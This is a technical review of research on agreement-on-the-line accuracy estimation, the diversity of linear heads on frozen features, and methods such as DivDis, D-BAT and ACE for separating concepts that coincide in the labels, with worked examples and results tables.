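Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when models' accuracy on source data predicts their accuracy on target data along a straight line, agreement rates between pairs of neural networks follow nearly the same line. Computing agreement requires no labels, so a practitioner can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on unlabeled target data.

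Applying the inverse of Φ to both quantities first makes their relationship closer to linear. Suppose the line fitted to agreement has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A head with 90 percent accuracy on source data has a transformed value of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.78, and applying Φ gives 78 percent accuracy on target data.

The method works only if agreement falls along with accuracy. Models that make the same mistakes keep agreeing as they become less accurate, so the estimate is too high. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reported that the effect seemed to hold only for neural networks, and linear classifiers trained directly on the pixels of small photographs did not show it.

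Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that linear heads on frozen features can also show agreement-on-the-line. They trained heads on CLIP's frozen features of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the head's starting weights, the order of the training images, or the random 10 percent of the training images each head received. They also stopped training at different times to get heads with a wide range of accuracies.

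In all three cases, agreement on clean and corrupted images followed a straight line. Only random starting weights produced a line that matched the one for accuracy. When heads differed in the order or selection of training images, agreement fell much less than accuracy. The table shows the average error in the accuracy estimates, as a percentage of the true accuracy. Saxena and colleagues used two closely related estimators, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

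| Network and data | Part trained | Random starting weights | Random data order | Random data subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, corrupted CIFAR-10 | head only | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| CLIP, OfficeHome, heads trained on art | head only | 14.1 | 20.7 | 120.9 |
| CLIP, OfficeHome, heads trained on clip art | head only | 12.2 | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| CLIP, OfficeHome, heads trained on product images | head only | 13.6 | 110.5 | 93.0 |
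| GPT2-Medium, sentence pairs | head only | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| OPT-125M, sentence pairs | head only | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| CLIP, corrupted CIFAR-10 | whole network | 29.4 | 70.0 | 33.6 |
| OPT-125M, sentence pairs | whole network | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

OfficeHome contains pictures of 65 kinds of objects in four styles, and each head was trained on one style and tested on the other three. For heads trained on real-world photographs, the errors were 10 percent with random starting weights, 33 percent with random order and 3,078 percent with random subsets. Percentage errors this large can arise when the true accuracy is close to zero. GPT2-Medium is an exception to the general pattern in the sentence-pair task, where the model judges how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. With that model, random subsets gave slightly better estimates than random starting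 weights.

Early stopping probably explains the advantage of random starting weights. Saxena and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 heads with a small step size and stopped many of them early, so each head probably kept much of its starting weights. Heads that differed only in the order or selection of training images started with the same weights, so whatever remained of those weights was the same in each head. When the researchers trained a whole network from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, all three sources of randomness worked.

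The test closest to the few-label setting used ten labeled CIFAR-10 images per class. With random starting weights, linear fits still explained about 99 percent of the variation in both accuracy and agreement. However, many heads in these experiments were far less accurate than the best one and would fall outside a Rashomon set with a small tolerance. The experiments show that head initialization can create useful disagreement, but they do not measure predictive multiplicity among near-optimal heads.

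The method also fails on some shifts. For images with one type of random noise added, the line explained only 85 percent of the variation in agreement, and the accuracy estimates were off by 66 percent on average. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. A practitioner can at least check, without any labels, how well the line fits agreement.

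### The theory for linear heads

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, 2025) proved that linear classifiers can show the same effect when each class is normally distributed. They approximated a head trained from random starting weights as a blend of a random vector and the best possible classifier. According to Ying and colleagues, the similarity between heads in this theory is mathematically equivalent to the Mahalanobis cosine.

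A simplified version shows how the two lines can match. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the best head classifies all of them correctly, and a head stopped early is the best head plus a remnant of its random start. The scores from these two parts are uncorrelated, and on source data the best head's scores have three times the standard deviation of the remnant's. The cosine between the stopped head and the best head is then 3/√10, or 0.95, so the stopped head misclassifies 10 percent of inputs. Two such heads with unrelated remnants have a cosine of 0.9 and disagree on 14 percent.

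Now suppose that on target data the part from the best head varies only 1.5 times as much as the remnant. Each head misclassifies 19 percent of inputs, and the two disagree on 26 percent. A less fully trained head that misclassifies 14 percent of source inputs would misclassify about 24 percent of target inputs. Disagreement rises by nearly the same amount as error does from the same starting level, as the method requires. If the two heads had the same remnant, they would be identical and never disagree on either dataset, even though both would be less accurate on target data.

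The 2025 proof also shows that when the lines are imperfect, the scatter of agreement around its line must grow in proportion to the scatter of accuracy, which supports using a poor fit as a warning. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studied a related case in which a network's first layer has random, fixed weights and the model predicts numbers instead of classes. It found that the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts, so an estimate based on disagreement could be consistently too high or too low even when the line fits well.

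### Heads with equal accuracy and different boundaries

Heads that agree on nearly every test input can still have boundaries at different distances from those inputs. This affects *counterfactual explanations*, which show a small change to an input that would reverse a model's decision. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, tested this by training several linear heads on the same frozen features. Within each experiment, the heads differed only in their starting weights. The datasets covered simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries.

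For each test input, the researchers moved the feature vector in small steps toward the class with the second-highest score, staying within a fixed distance of the original vector. They stopped when the predicted class changed or when they reached the step limit. They then recorded the share of inputs whose predicted class changed.

This share often varied much more than accuracy. For film reviews with features from BERT, a language model, all heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but the success rate of the search varied by 33 percentage points. The success rate varied most, by 59 points, for posters and plots with features from two separate networks, where accuracy varied by 2 points. For chest X-rays with features from one image network, the success rate varied by only 6 points. With features from another, it varied by 36 points, but those heads were not equally good, since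 their accuracy varied by 14 points.

The researchers also compared each head with a linear SVM trained on the same features, as a maximum-margin reference. The search generally succeeded more often, and with smaller changes, for heads closer to the SVM. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the success rate and the difference in average margin from the SVM was −0.97. In a separate test, increasing the penalty on the weights changed the average distance to the boundary but barely affected accuracy. The search succeeded less often for heads with larger distances.

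Some of this variation may come from the search itself. The search raises the target class's score by moving along that class's weight vector. Doubling all of a head's weights leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes each step twice as long. Adding the same vector to every class's weights also leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the search's direction. Two heads with identical decision boundaries could therefore have different success rates. Gemou and colleagues found their rankings of models broadly stable when they changed the search settings, though less so when they changed the step size and the distance limit.

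For a linear head with two classes, an analyst can avoid this problem by calculating the distance to the nearest counterfactual directly. It equals the distance to the boundary, |w·z|/‖w‖. The counterfactual may not correspond to any realistic photograph or review, a limitation Gemou and colleagues also acknowledge for their own results.

The heads in this study probably differ because training was incomplete. The researchers trained penalized linear classifiers and used validation accuracy to decide when to stop. Accuracy can stop improving long before the weights reach the optimum, so the starting weights could still affect the boundary without changing validation accuracy.

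### Failing on the same people

Many organizations now build classifiers on the same few pretrained networks, so their classifiers may all fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization* and measure it by dividing the share of people whom every classifier fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three classifiers each fail 10 percent of people, independent failures would leave 0.1 percent failed by all three, so an actual share of 2 percent would give a ratio of 20.

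In these experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization. Sharing a pretrained model across different tasks had mixed effects, which depended substantially on how developers adapted the model in both vision and language. A shared network therefore does not by itself determine whether its classifiers fail the same people.

The later experiments by Saxena and colleagues provide indirect evidence about classifiers that perform the same task. Suppose two heads are each 60 percent accurate on target data but agree on 90 percent of inputs. They must then be wrong together on at least 35 percent of inputs, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent. Heads that differ only in the order or selection of training images tend to share errors in this way, because they continue to agree as their accuracy falls. Random starting weights reduce the overlap, at least in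 heads that stop training early. If two organizations train a penalized logistic head to completion on the same features and labels, with the same penalty, they get the same head and fail the same people, however large the Rashomon set is.

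## Experiments in which two concepts fit the labels equally well

Retrained heads often disagree, but retraining alone cannot show whether they disagree about a concept a person would recognize. Other researchers choose two concepts, make them coincide on every labeled example, and then check whether the resulting heads match either one.

### The design and the datasets

In the source data the two concepts always occur together, so a head that detects either one fits every label. In the target data one sometimes occurs without the other. Training may use the target inputs but not the target labels for either concept. The researchers use those labels afterwards to measure how closely each head follows each concept.

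Aligned AI built a benchmark called HappyFaces based on Armstrong's example, in which smiling faces have "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". The labeled images contain only these two combinations, while the unlabeled images contain all four. The task is to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

The benchmark has two scores: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 percent accuracy, and their average accuracy as the mix rate goes from 0 to 30 percent. An average accuracy near 75 percent is little evidence that they have learned both concepts, because two classifiers that both follow the word can reach it. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression, they are right about the word every time and about the expression half the time.

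Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Originally, about 5 percent of the 4,795 training images had a mismatched background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed these images so that the background matches the bird in every training image. They did the same for several pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that in one version everyone with an open mouth wears lipstick and nobody else does.

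Digit-and-object composites join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the most common version, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Networks trained on these images usually learn the digit and ignore the object because the digit is much easier to recognize.

### Four ways to push heads apart

Four methods fit every head to the source labels with the usual loss and add a term that makes the heads differ from one another. The methods themselves differ mainly in this term.

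In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of similar models and penalize the alignment of their input gradients. A model's input gradient measures how much its output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, so models with different gradients respond to different parts. According to Lee and colleagues, the method applies this penalty to features from a pretrained network. For a linear head on frozen features z, the gradient of the score w·z is w. The penalty on two heads w and v therefore depends on w·v, and it is zero when the heads are at right angles.

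In the wolf example, the animal head (1, 0) and the ground head (0, 1) are at right angles, so the penalty allows the pair we want. But it also allows pairs that give identical predictions. If a third feature tracks the ground exactly as the second does, the heads (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same predictions even though they are at right angles. As described earlier, angles don't account for how the features vary together.

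The other three methods compare predictions on unlabeled target inputs instead. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes the heads' predictions statistically independent. Its loss is

The training loss adds the source loss of every head, λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads, and λ₂ times the deviation of each head's label frequencies from the expected ones.

The mutual information between two heads is

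I = Σ p(i, j) log₂ [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ],

where p(i, j) is the share of target inputs that the first head labels i and the second labels j, estimated from their predicted probabilities. If both heads use each label half the time and always agree, I is 1 bit. If they agree on exactly half of the inputs, I is 0. If they always disagree, I is 1 bit again. Lee and colleagues wanted this last property, because a head and its exact opposite disagree everywhere but rely on the same features. The optional λ₂ term keeps a head from giving every target input the same label.

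D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards disagreement directly. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the positive class, each target input adds

−log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

to the loss, where the expression in brackets is the probability that the two models disagree. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.20, while 0.9 and 0.9 add 1.71. D-BAT trains one model at a time and holds the earlier ones fixed.

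ACE, introduced by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trains two heads to disagree on only some of the target inputs. It is based on the idea that even slight differences between the heads indicate where their concepts might separate. At each step, ACE finds the inputs on which the heads are most likely to disagree and trains the heads to disagree there more confidently. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines how many inputs ACE selects. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

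With two heads there are two patterns of disagreement, positive–negative and negative–positive. For each pattern, ACE multiplies the two heads' probabilities for the required labels, selects the k inputs with the highest products and adds the average of

−log(head 1's probability for its assigned label) − log(head 2's probability for its assigned label)

over those inputs. All other target inputs add nothing.

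### One step of ACE

In the wolf example with heads (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the first head relies slightly more on the animal and the second slightly more on the ground. With six unlabeled photographs and a lower bound of one third on the mix rate, split evenly between the two patterns, k = 1 for each pattern.

| Photograph (animal, ground) | P(wolf), head 1 | P(wolf), head 2 | Product for wolf–dog | Product for dog–wolf | P(wolf) after the step |
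|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Dog on grass (−1, −1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Wolf on grass (1, −1) | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.36** | 0.16 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| Dog on snow (−1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | **0.36** | 0.23, 0.77 |
| Wolf on patchy snow (1, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.84, 0.67 |
| Half-hidden dog on grass (−0.5, −1) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23, 0.14 |

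The wolf on grass has the highest product for wolf–dog, and the dog on snow has the highest for dog–wolf. ACE therefore gives head 1 the targets "wolf" and "dog" for these two photographs and head 2 the opposite. Each photograph adds −2 log 0.60, or 1.03, to the loss.

For a linear head, a gradient step adds the step size times (target − probability) × z for each selected photograph, with 1 as the target for a wolf and 0 for a dog. With a step size of 0.5, head 1 changes by

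0.5 × [0.4 × (1, −1) − 0.4 × (−1, 1)] = (0.4, −0.4)

and becomes (1.6, 0.4). Head 2 becomes (0.4, 1.6). The loss from the two photographs falls from 2.05 to 1.05, and the heads now differ clearly on both. Neither head's score changes on the labeled photographs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the step doesn't increase the source loss at all. Repeating it moves one head toward the animal and the other toward the ground.

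Too high a bound makes ACE train the heads to disagree in ways that neither concept supports. Suppose the user sets the bound at two thirds, so that k = 2. ACE would also select the wolf on patchy snow for the wolf–dog pattern and train head 2 to call it a dog, although it is a wolf under both concepts. For dog–wolf, the second choice would be the wolf on grass, which would then have opposite targets under the two patterns.

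### Why the mix rate matters

Daniels and colleagues compare the methods by asking when a correct pair of heads, one for each concept, has the lowest disagreement loss. With DivDis, this happens only when the two concepts are independent on the target data. If each concept applies to half of the inputs, independent concepts disagree on half of them, so DivDis suits a mix rate of 0.5. At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, and an incorrect pair that disagrees more often has a lower DivDis loss.

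The best mix rate for DivDis changes when the classes are uneven. Two independent concepts that each apply to 10 percent of inputs disagree on 18 percent of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues used, which pairs hair color with gender, the concepts are independent at a mix rate of about 0.75.

With D-BAT, the correct pair reaches the minimum loss only if the concepts disagree on every target input (a mix rate of 1). With ACE, the correct pair reaches it if the assumed rate for each pattern is no higher than the true rate, because ACE can then select only inputs on which the concepts disagree, and a correct pair classifies those with certainty.

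This requirement is weak. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training also meets it, because a correct pair of heads minimizes the source loss, but two identical heads minimize it too. The analysis identifies cases in which a method penalizes the right answer, but it can't establish that training will find the right answer when the method doesn't penalize it.

They tested the predictions on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each network had two heads, and their setup implies that they trained the network along with the heads. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly at lower rates. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both lost accuracy as the rate moved away from those values. D-BAT's typical accuracy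 was low at every mix rate, probably because in several datasets neither concept was much simpler than the other. Its first model then tends to learn a mixture of the two, so the next model has no single concept to disagree with.

A user rarely knows the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several bounds and choosing the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises sharply. The rise was a strong signal for synthetic images and a moderate one for realistic photographs. They used the true answers to set the threshold for a sharp rise, so the procedure still needs testing on new datasets.

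The comparison also comes from people with a stake in the result. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the paper, and a footnote describes ACE as "patent pending". They and their colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so the size of ACE's advantage depends on how well they tuned those methods. Readers can check the argument about mix rates without running any experiments.

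### Which concepts the heads recovered

Aligned AI tested its own method, unpublished at the time, on HappyFaces and compared it with DivDis. The method's accuracy averaged 90.3 percent over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent and was highest, at 92.5 percent, at a mix rate of 10 percent. The company did not specify in its announcement whether the network was frozen.

Lee and colleagues trained the whole network with two heads and used 16 labeled target examples to choose between them. They report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of the two attributes a classifier classifies least accurately. A classifier that follows the wrong attribute perfectly scores zero. The table compares DivDis with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group in the labeled data.

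| Intended concept and its competitor | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| Contradiction between sentences, negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

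DivDis did best in five of the six cases. For wavy hair, ordinary training already favored the intended concept, and pushing the heads apart reduced accuracy. On the digit-and-object composites, DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy for the object, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

Correlations in real data are seldom complete. In the original Waterbirds data, the background doesn't match the bird in 5 percent of the images. Daniels and colleagues used this data to test whether two heads trained only on bird labels would recover both the bird and the background. Their setup again implies that they trained the network rather than using frozen features.

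| Method | Accuracy for bird | Accuracy for background | Worst-group accuracy for bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 recovered the background with over 90 percent accuracy, although a head that predicts the background perfectly would misclassify 5 percent of the source labels. Such a head is in a Rashomon set defined by error rate only if the tolerance is at least about 5 percentage points. ACE was also more accurate than DivDis at classifying the bird, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

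In chest X-rays, the ambiguity occurs naturally. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Lee and colleagues trained a network with DivDis on such images, using unlabeled images in which half of the patients had drains. AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The gain for patients without a drain was far smaller than the gains on ambiguities that experimenters created.

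### Was the intended concept already in the features?

In most of these experiments the network changes during training, so a better result could come from better features, a better head or both. *Last-layer retraining* separates these effects. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network normally on biased data. They then freeze its features and fit only a new head, on a small set in which all combinations of the attributes are equally common. If the new head follows the intended concept, the frozen features must already have encoded that concept linearly, and only the old head was wrong. In the title of their 2022 paper, they claim that retraining the last layer is "sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations".

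Lee and colleagues tested the method under complete correlation on Waterbirds and CelebA, with between 4 and 128 labeled target examples. Retraining the last layer used these labels much more efficiently than adding them to ordinary training, but DivDis with 4 labels did better than either approach with 128.

This qualifies the original claim in two ways. First, a concept's head can be hard to find even when the features encode the concept. A network of the kind used here produces about 2,000 features, so 128 labels leave most directions of a new head undetermined, whereas DivDis only needs enough labels to choose between two finished heads. Second, training on completely correlated data doesn't push a network to encode the second concept well, and no head can recover information missing from the features. Lee and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, because DivDis also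 trained its features differently.

A test on images that combine a digit with an object suggests that a network's features can retain some information about a concept the network ignores. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) froze five small networks whose predictions depended almost entirely on the digit, then trained a linear probe on their combined middle layers to tell cars from trucks. The probe was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yunis warns that the 65 percent figure is probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the original network.

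### Do disagreeing heads correspond to concepts?

Many heads can fit the labels and still disagree with each other when the designers planted only two concepts, as Lee and colleagues' simplest experiment shows. They used points in a plane, where the labeled points lie in two opposite quadrants and either coordinate alone predicts the label. There was no pretrained network, and each head was a linear classifier on the two coordinates. DivDis with 20 heads found boundaries at many different angles, which together covered the whole range of linear classifiers that fit the data. All 20 heads fit the labels, and most of them used a mixture of the two coordinates.

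Randomly trained heads can also miss concepts that are in the set. In a version with three coordinates, independently trained models all used a roughly equal mixture of the three, while DivDis heads relied much more on single coordinates. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, Lee and colleagues trained two models independently and used target labels to choose the better one. Its worst-group accuracy was 36.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for DivDis. A search for different models can fail too, since their implementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4 percent with two models.

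The ellipsoid from the wolf example shows why random draws are so unlikely to match a concept. With a penalty of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the Rashomon set contains both the animal head and the ground head. Each is about 0.71 from the best head along the direction that separates animal from ground, and the set extends to 1 in that direction. With two features, a uniform draw from the set has a standard deviation of 0.5 in this direction, so heads that rely mainly on one concept are common. Adding 510 features that equal zero on the labeled photographs keeps both concept heads in the set but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√514, or 0.044. Each concept head is then 16 standard deviations from the best head, and no realistic number of draws would include one like it.

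Half of the random heads still classify the wolf on grass as a wolf and half as a dog, by very small margins. If the photograph also has a component of length 5 in the additional features, that component changes the scores about 3.5 times as much as the animal and the ground do, so the heads disagree mostly for reasons unrelated to either concept.

A targeted search can therefore show that the set contains a particular concept, if someone can recognize the concept or has labels to check it. Neither the number of heads nor the amount of disagreement between them measures how many concepts the set contains. A failed search is weak evidence that no second concept exists, as the next experiment suggests.

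Each image in Teney and colleagues' collage task combines a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. These are the four planted concepts, and all four predict the label in the source data. Lee and colleagues trained networks on this task with DivDis and compared the results with those of the gradient penalty, which used a separately trained network for each model. For each concept, the table gives the highest accuracy of any model in the set. The top row gives the accuracy of a model trained directly on labels for that concept.

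| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the concept's own labels | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

Every method found the digit, but none came close to the attainable accuracy for the photograph. DivDis with four heads was barely better than guessing on the photograph, although the photograph predicted the source labels perfectly. When the gradient-penalty models shared most of their weights, they found only the digit. The same happened when Lee and colleagues doubled the image resolution. But with up to 96 separate models, the gradient penalty did better than DivDis on the original images.

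### What the methods assume

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need unlabeled target data that include examples on which the two concepts give different labels. If every unlabeled wolf stands on snow, forcing heads to disagree can't separate the animal from the ground. The methods can also fail when the target data differ from the source data in some irrelevant way. Suppose every target photograph comes from a new camera, and one feature is 0 for the old camera and 1 for the new one. The head a + b − 5 × (camera) fits all the source labels and classifies every ordinary target photograph as a dog. It therefore disagrees with the animal head about every ordinary target wolf without representing a second concept. *Agree to Disagree* reports that D-BAT fails to find diverse features when telling the two datasets apart is easier. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE, whose heads can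 learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features.

Frozen features with few labels make this problem worse. By the counting argument, if the labeled and unlabeled feature vectors are linearly independent, linear heads can fit the labels and produce any pattern of predictions on the unlabeled images. Two heads' predictions on those images can then be perfectly independent, differ everywhere, or differ on exactly the inputs ACE selects, regardless of what the images show. Waterbirds with complete correlation has 4,555 labeled photographs, so success there is weak evidence of success with a head trained on 32. With so few labels, excluding these arbitrary solutions requires a limit on the weights.

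The number of heads is another assumption. Lee and colleagues call it crucial to use the correct number, and two heads did worse than four on the collages. The correct number isn't obvious even with two attributes. A commenter on Aligned AI's announcement suggested sorting the HappyFaces images into four clusters, using the labels to identify two of them, and then assigning the other two. There are four ways to assign them, all consistent with the labels: by expression, by word, by "smiling or marked HAPPY", and by "smiling and marked HAPPY". A linear head with a constant can represent all four. The λ₂ term in DivDis penalizes the last two if the user expects equal numbers of happy and sad images.

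Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which a language model learns to predict sensor readings that someone may have falsified. In their data, good readings can accompany a bad outcome, but nobody falsifies readings when the outcome is good. The two concepts, good readings and a good outcome, can therefore disagree in only one way, and the researchers set ACE to search for only that pattern. About 10 percent of the untrusted examples had falsified readings. On one dataset ACE came within 0.01 of the best method's AUROC of 0.985, and on another it fell short of the best method's 0.961 but beat the simple baselines. The learning rates they list imply that they fine-tuned the language models.

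ACE also assumes that the boundaries of meaningful concepts pass through regions with few examples. Its confident targets push each boundary away from the selected inputs and into the gaps between clusters. If photographs of wolves and dogs form separate groups, this favors a head that classifies the animal over one that mixes concepts. It would help much less with a concept such as "tall", because height varies continuously. DivDis has no term that favors gaps, and Daniels and colleagues suggest this is why it is worse at recovering both concepts on realistic images.

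### Adapting at test time and training without pretrained features

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept several hypotheses while adapting a trained network to new inputs. They studied methods that adjust a network by making its predictions on unlabeled inputs more confident. They froze everything except the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals, so the head stays fixed while the features change, the reverse of fitting a head to frozen features.

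Five runs of one existing method on blurred photographs, differing only in random seed, ended with almost the same average entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249. Entropy measures how unsure the predictions are. Accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent. Runs that look equally good by entropy, the only measure available without labels, can therefore differ greatly in accuracy.

Shamsi and colleagues then adapted several copies of the normalization layers, using an added term to push the copies' predictions apart, and averaged those predictions. On the blurred photographs, accuracy was 38.4 percent for a single copy, 47.2 percent for an average of independent copies and 54.8 percent for an average of copies adapted with the added term. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, the figures were 60.6, 62.2 and 63.4 percent, so most of the smaller overall gain came from averaging independent copies or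 from the extra diversity in a few difficult cases. Averaging the copies improves accuracy, but we can't tell from these accuracies whether any copy matches a particular concept.

Yunis tested whether networks can learn different concepts without pretrained features or unlabeled target data. He trained small networks from scratch, in successive rounds, on images that combined a digit with an object. After each round, he found the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix and blocked the next network from using them. To see what a network relied on, he swapped either the digit or the object for one from the other class. In early rounds, swapping the digit caused nearly 100 percent error and swapping the object had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the object caused errors above 60 percent, so the networks had begun to use it. Blocking directions made the networks learn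 the object only when he took account of the matrix structure of the weights, not when he treated all the weights as one long vector.

The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained linear probes on the frozen features of ten networks and tested them on a related task. The probes were 30.4 percent accurate when he had blocked earlier directions and 29.8 percent accurate when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that the blocked networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form, since directions at right angles can carry the same information. Penalizing similarity between the networks' representations of the same images did better than random starts in this test, but he found no version that helped with language modeling.

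## Evidence from probes of trained networks

In the experiments with planted concepts, the designers knew which two concepts fit the labels, but researchers who probe an ordinary trained network don't. They label inputs for some property, such as whether a statement is true, and train a linear head to predict it from the frozen features. Heads whose weight vectors point in very different directions often work about equally well, which leaves it unclear whether they detect the same property.

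### Removing a direction and training again

*Iterative nullspace projection* removes a property from frozen features one direction at a time. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*, mainly to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. In each round, they train a linear classifier to predict the property and scale its weight vector w to length 1. They then replace every feature vector z with

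z − (w·z)w,

which has no component along w. The old classifier now scores every input zero, so they train a new one on the altered vectors. The rounds continue until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

Each new classifier's weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, because a penalty on the weights eliminates any component along a removed direction. Such a component would lengthen the weight vector without changing any score. The number of rounds is therefore the number of orthogonal directions that predict the property.

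Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. At first, a linear SVM perfectly distinguished male-biased from female-biased words. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, though a small neural network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions carry information about gender.

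The number of projections needed depends heavily on the classifier. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed the direction that joins the average vectors of the two classes. One such projection was enough, whereas the SVM version needed 10 to 15. Afterwards both classes have the same average vector m, so any head w gives both the same average score, w·m, and cannot score every positive example above every negative one. An SVM's direction depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary, so removing it can leave a difference between the averages for later rounds to remove.

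In the wolf example, the SVM's weight vector points along (1, 1). Removing that direction moves both labeled photographs to (0, 0), so the procedure stops after one round. If the first classifier had used only the animal feature, the ground feature would have remained and the procedure would have needed a second round.

The number of rounds measures redundancy in the features, not disagreement in predictions. Suppose each of ten features equals the label (+1 or −1) plus its own normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A procedure that removed one feature per round would take ten rounds, yet each single-feature head is wrong on only 2.3 percent of inputs, and any two disagree on about 4 percent. In the wolf example, the SVM version stops after one round, although the animal head and the ground head disagree on every wolf on grass. Classifiers from later rounds are also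 less accurate, so many would fall outside a Rashomon set with a small tolerance.

### Two directions for harmful intent

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained heads to recognize harmful requests from the frozen features of small language models. These models compute a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word). One head used the largest value each feature reached anywhere in the prompt, while the other used only the last token's vector. Each learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

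Across four models, the two heads were 73 degrees apart on average, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991, each on its own kind of features. Both kinds of features came from the same chat-formatted prompts, but the tokens were combined differently, which produced different feature vectors. The two heads therefore do not necessarily belong to the same Rashomon set.

In Gemma-3, the head trained on last-token features and the head trained on the largest values came from the same layer and were 63 degrees apart. When both were tested on the last-token features, their AUROCs were 0.989 and 0.994, respectively. If the classes are equally common and the scores in each are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures correspond to error rates of about 5 and 4 percent at the best thresholds. The heads can then disagree on at most about 9 percent of similar prompts, so the large angle exaggerates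 their disagreement.

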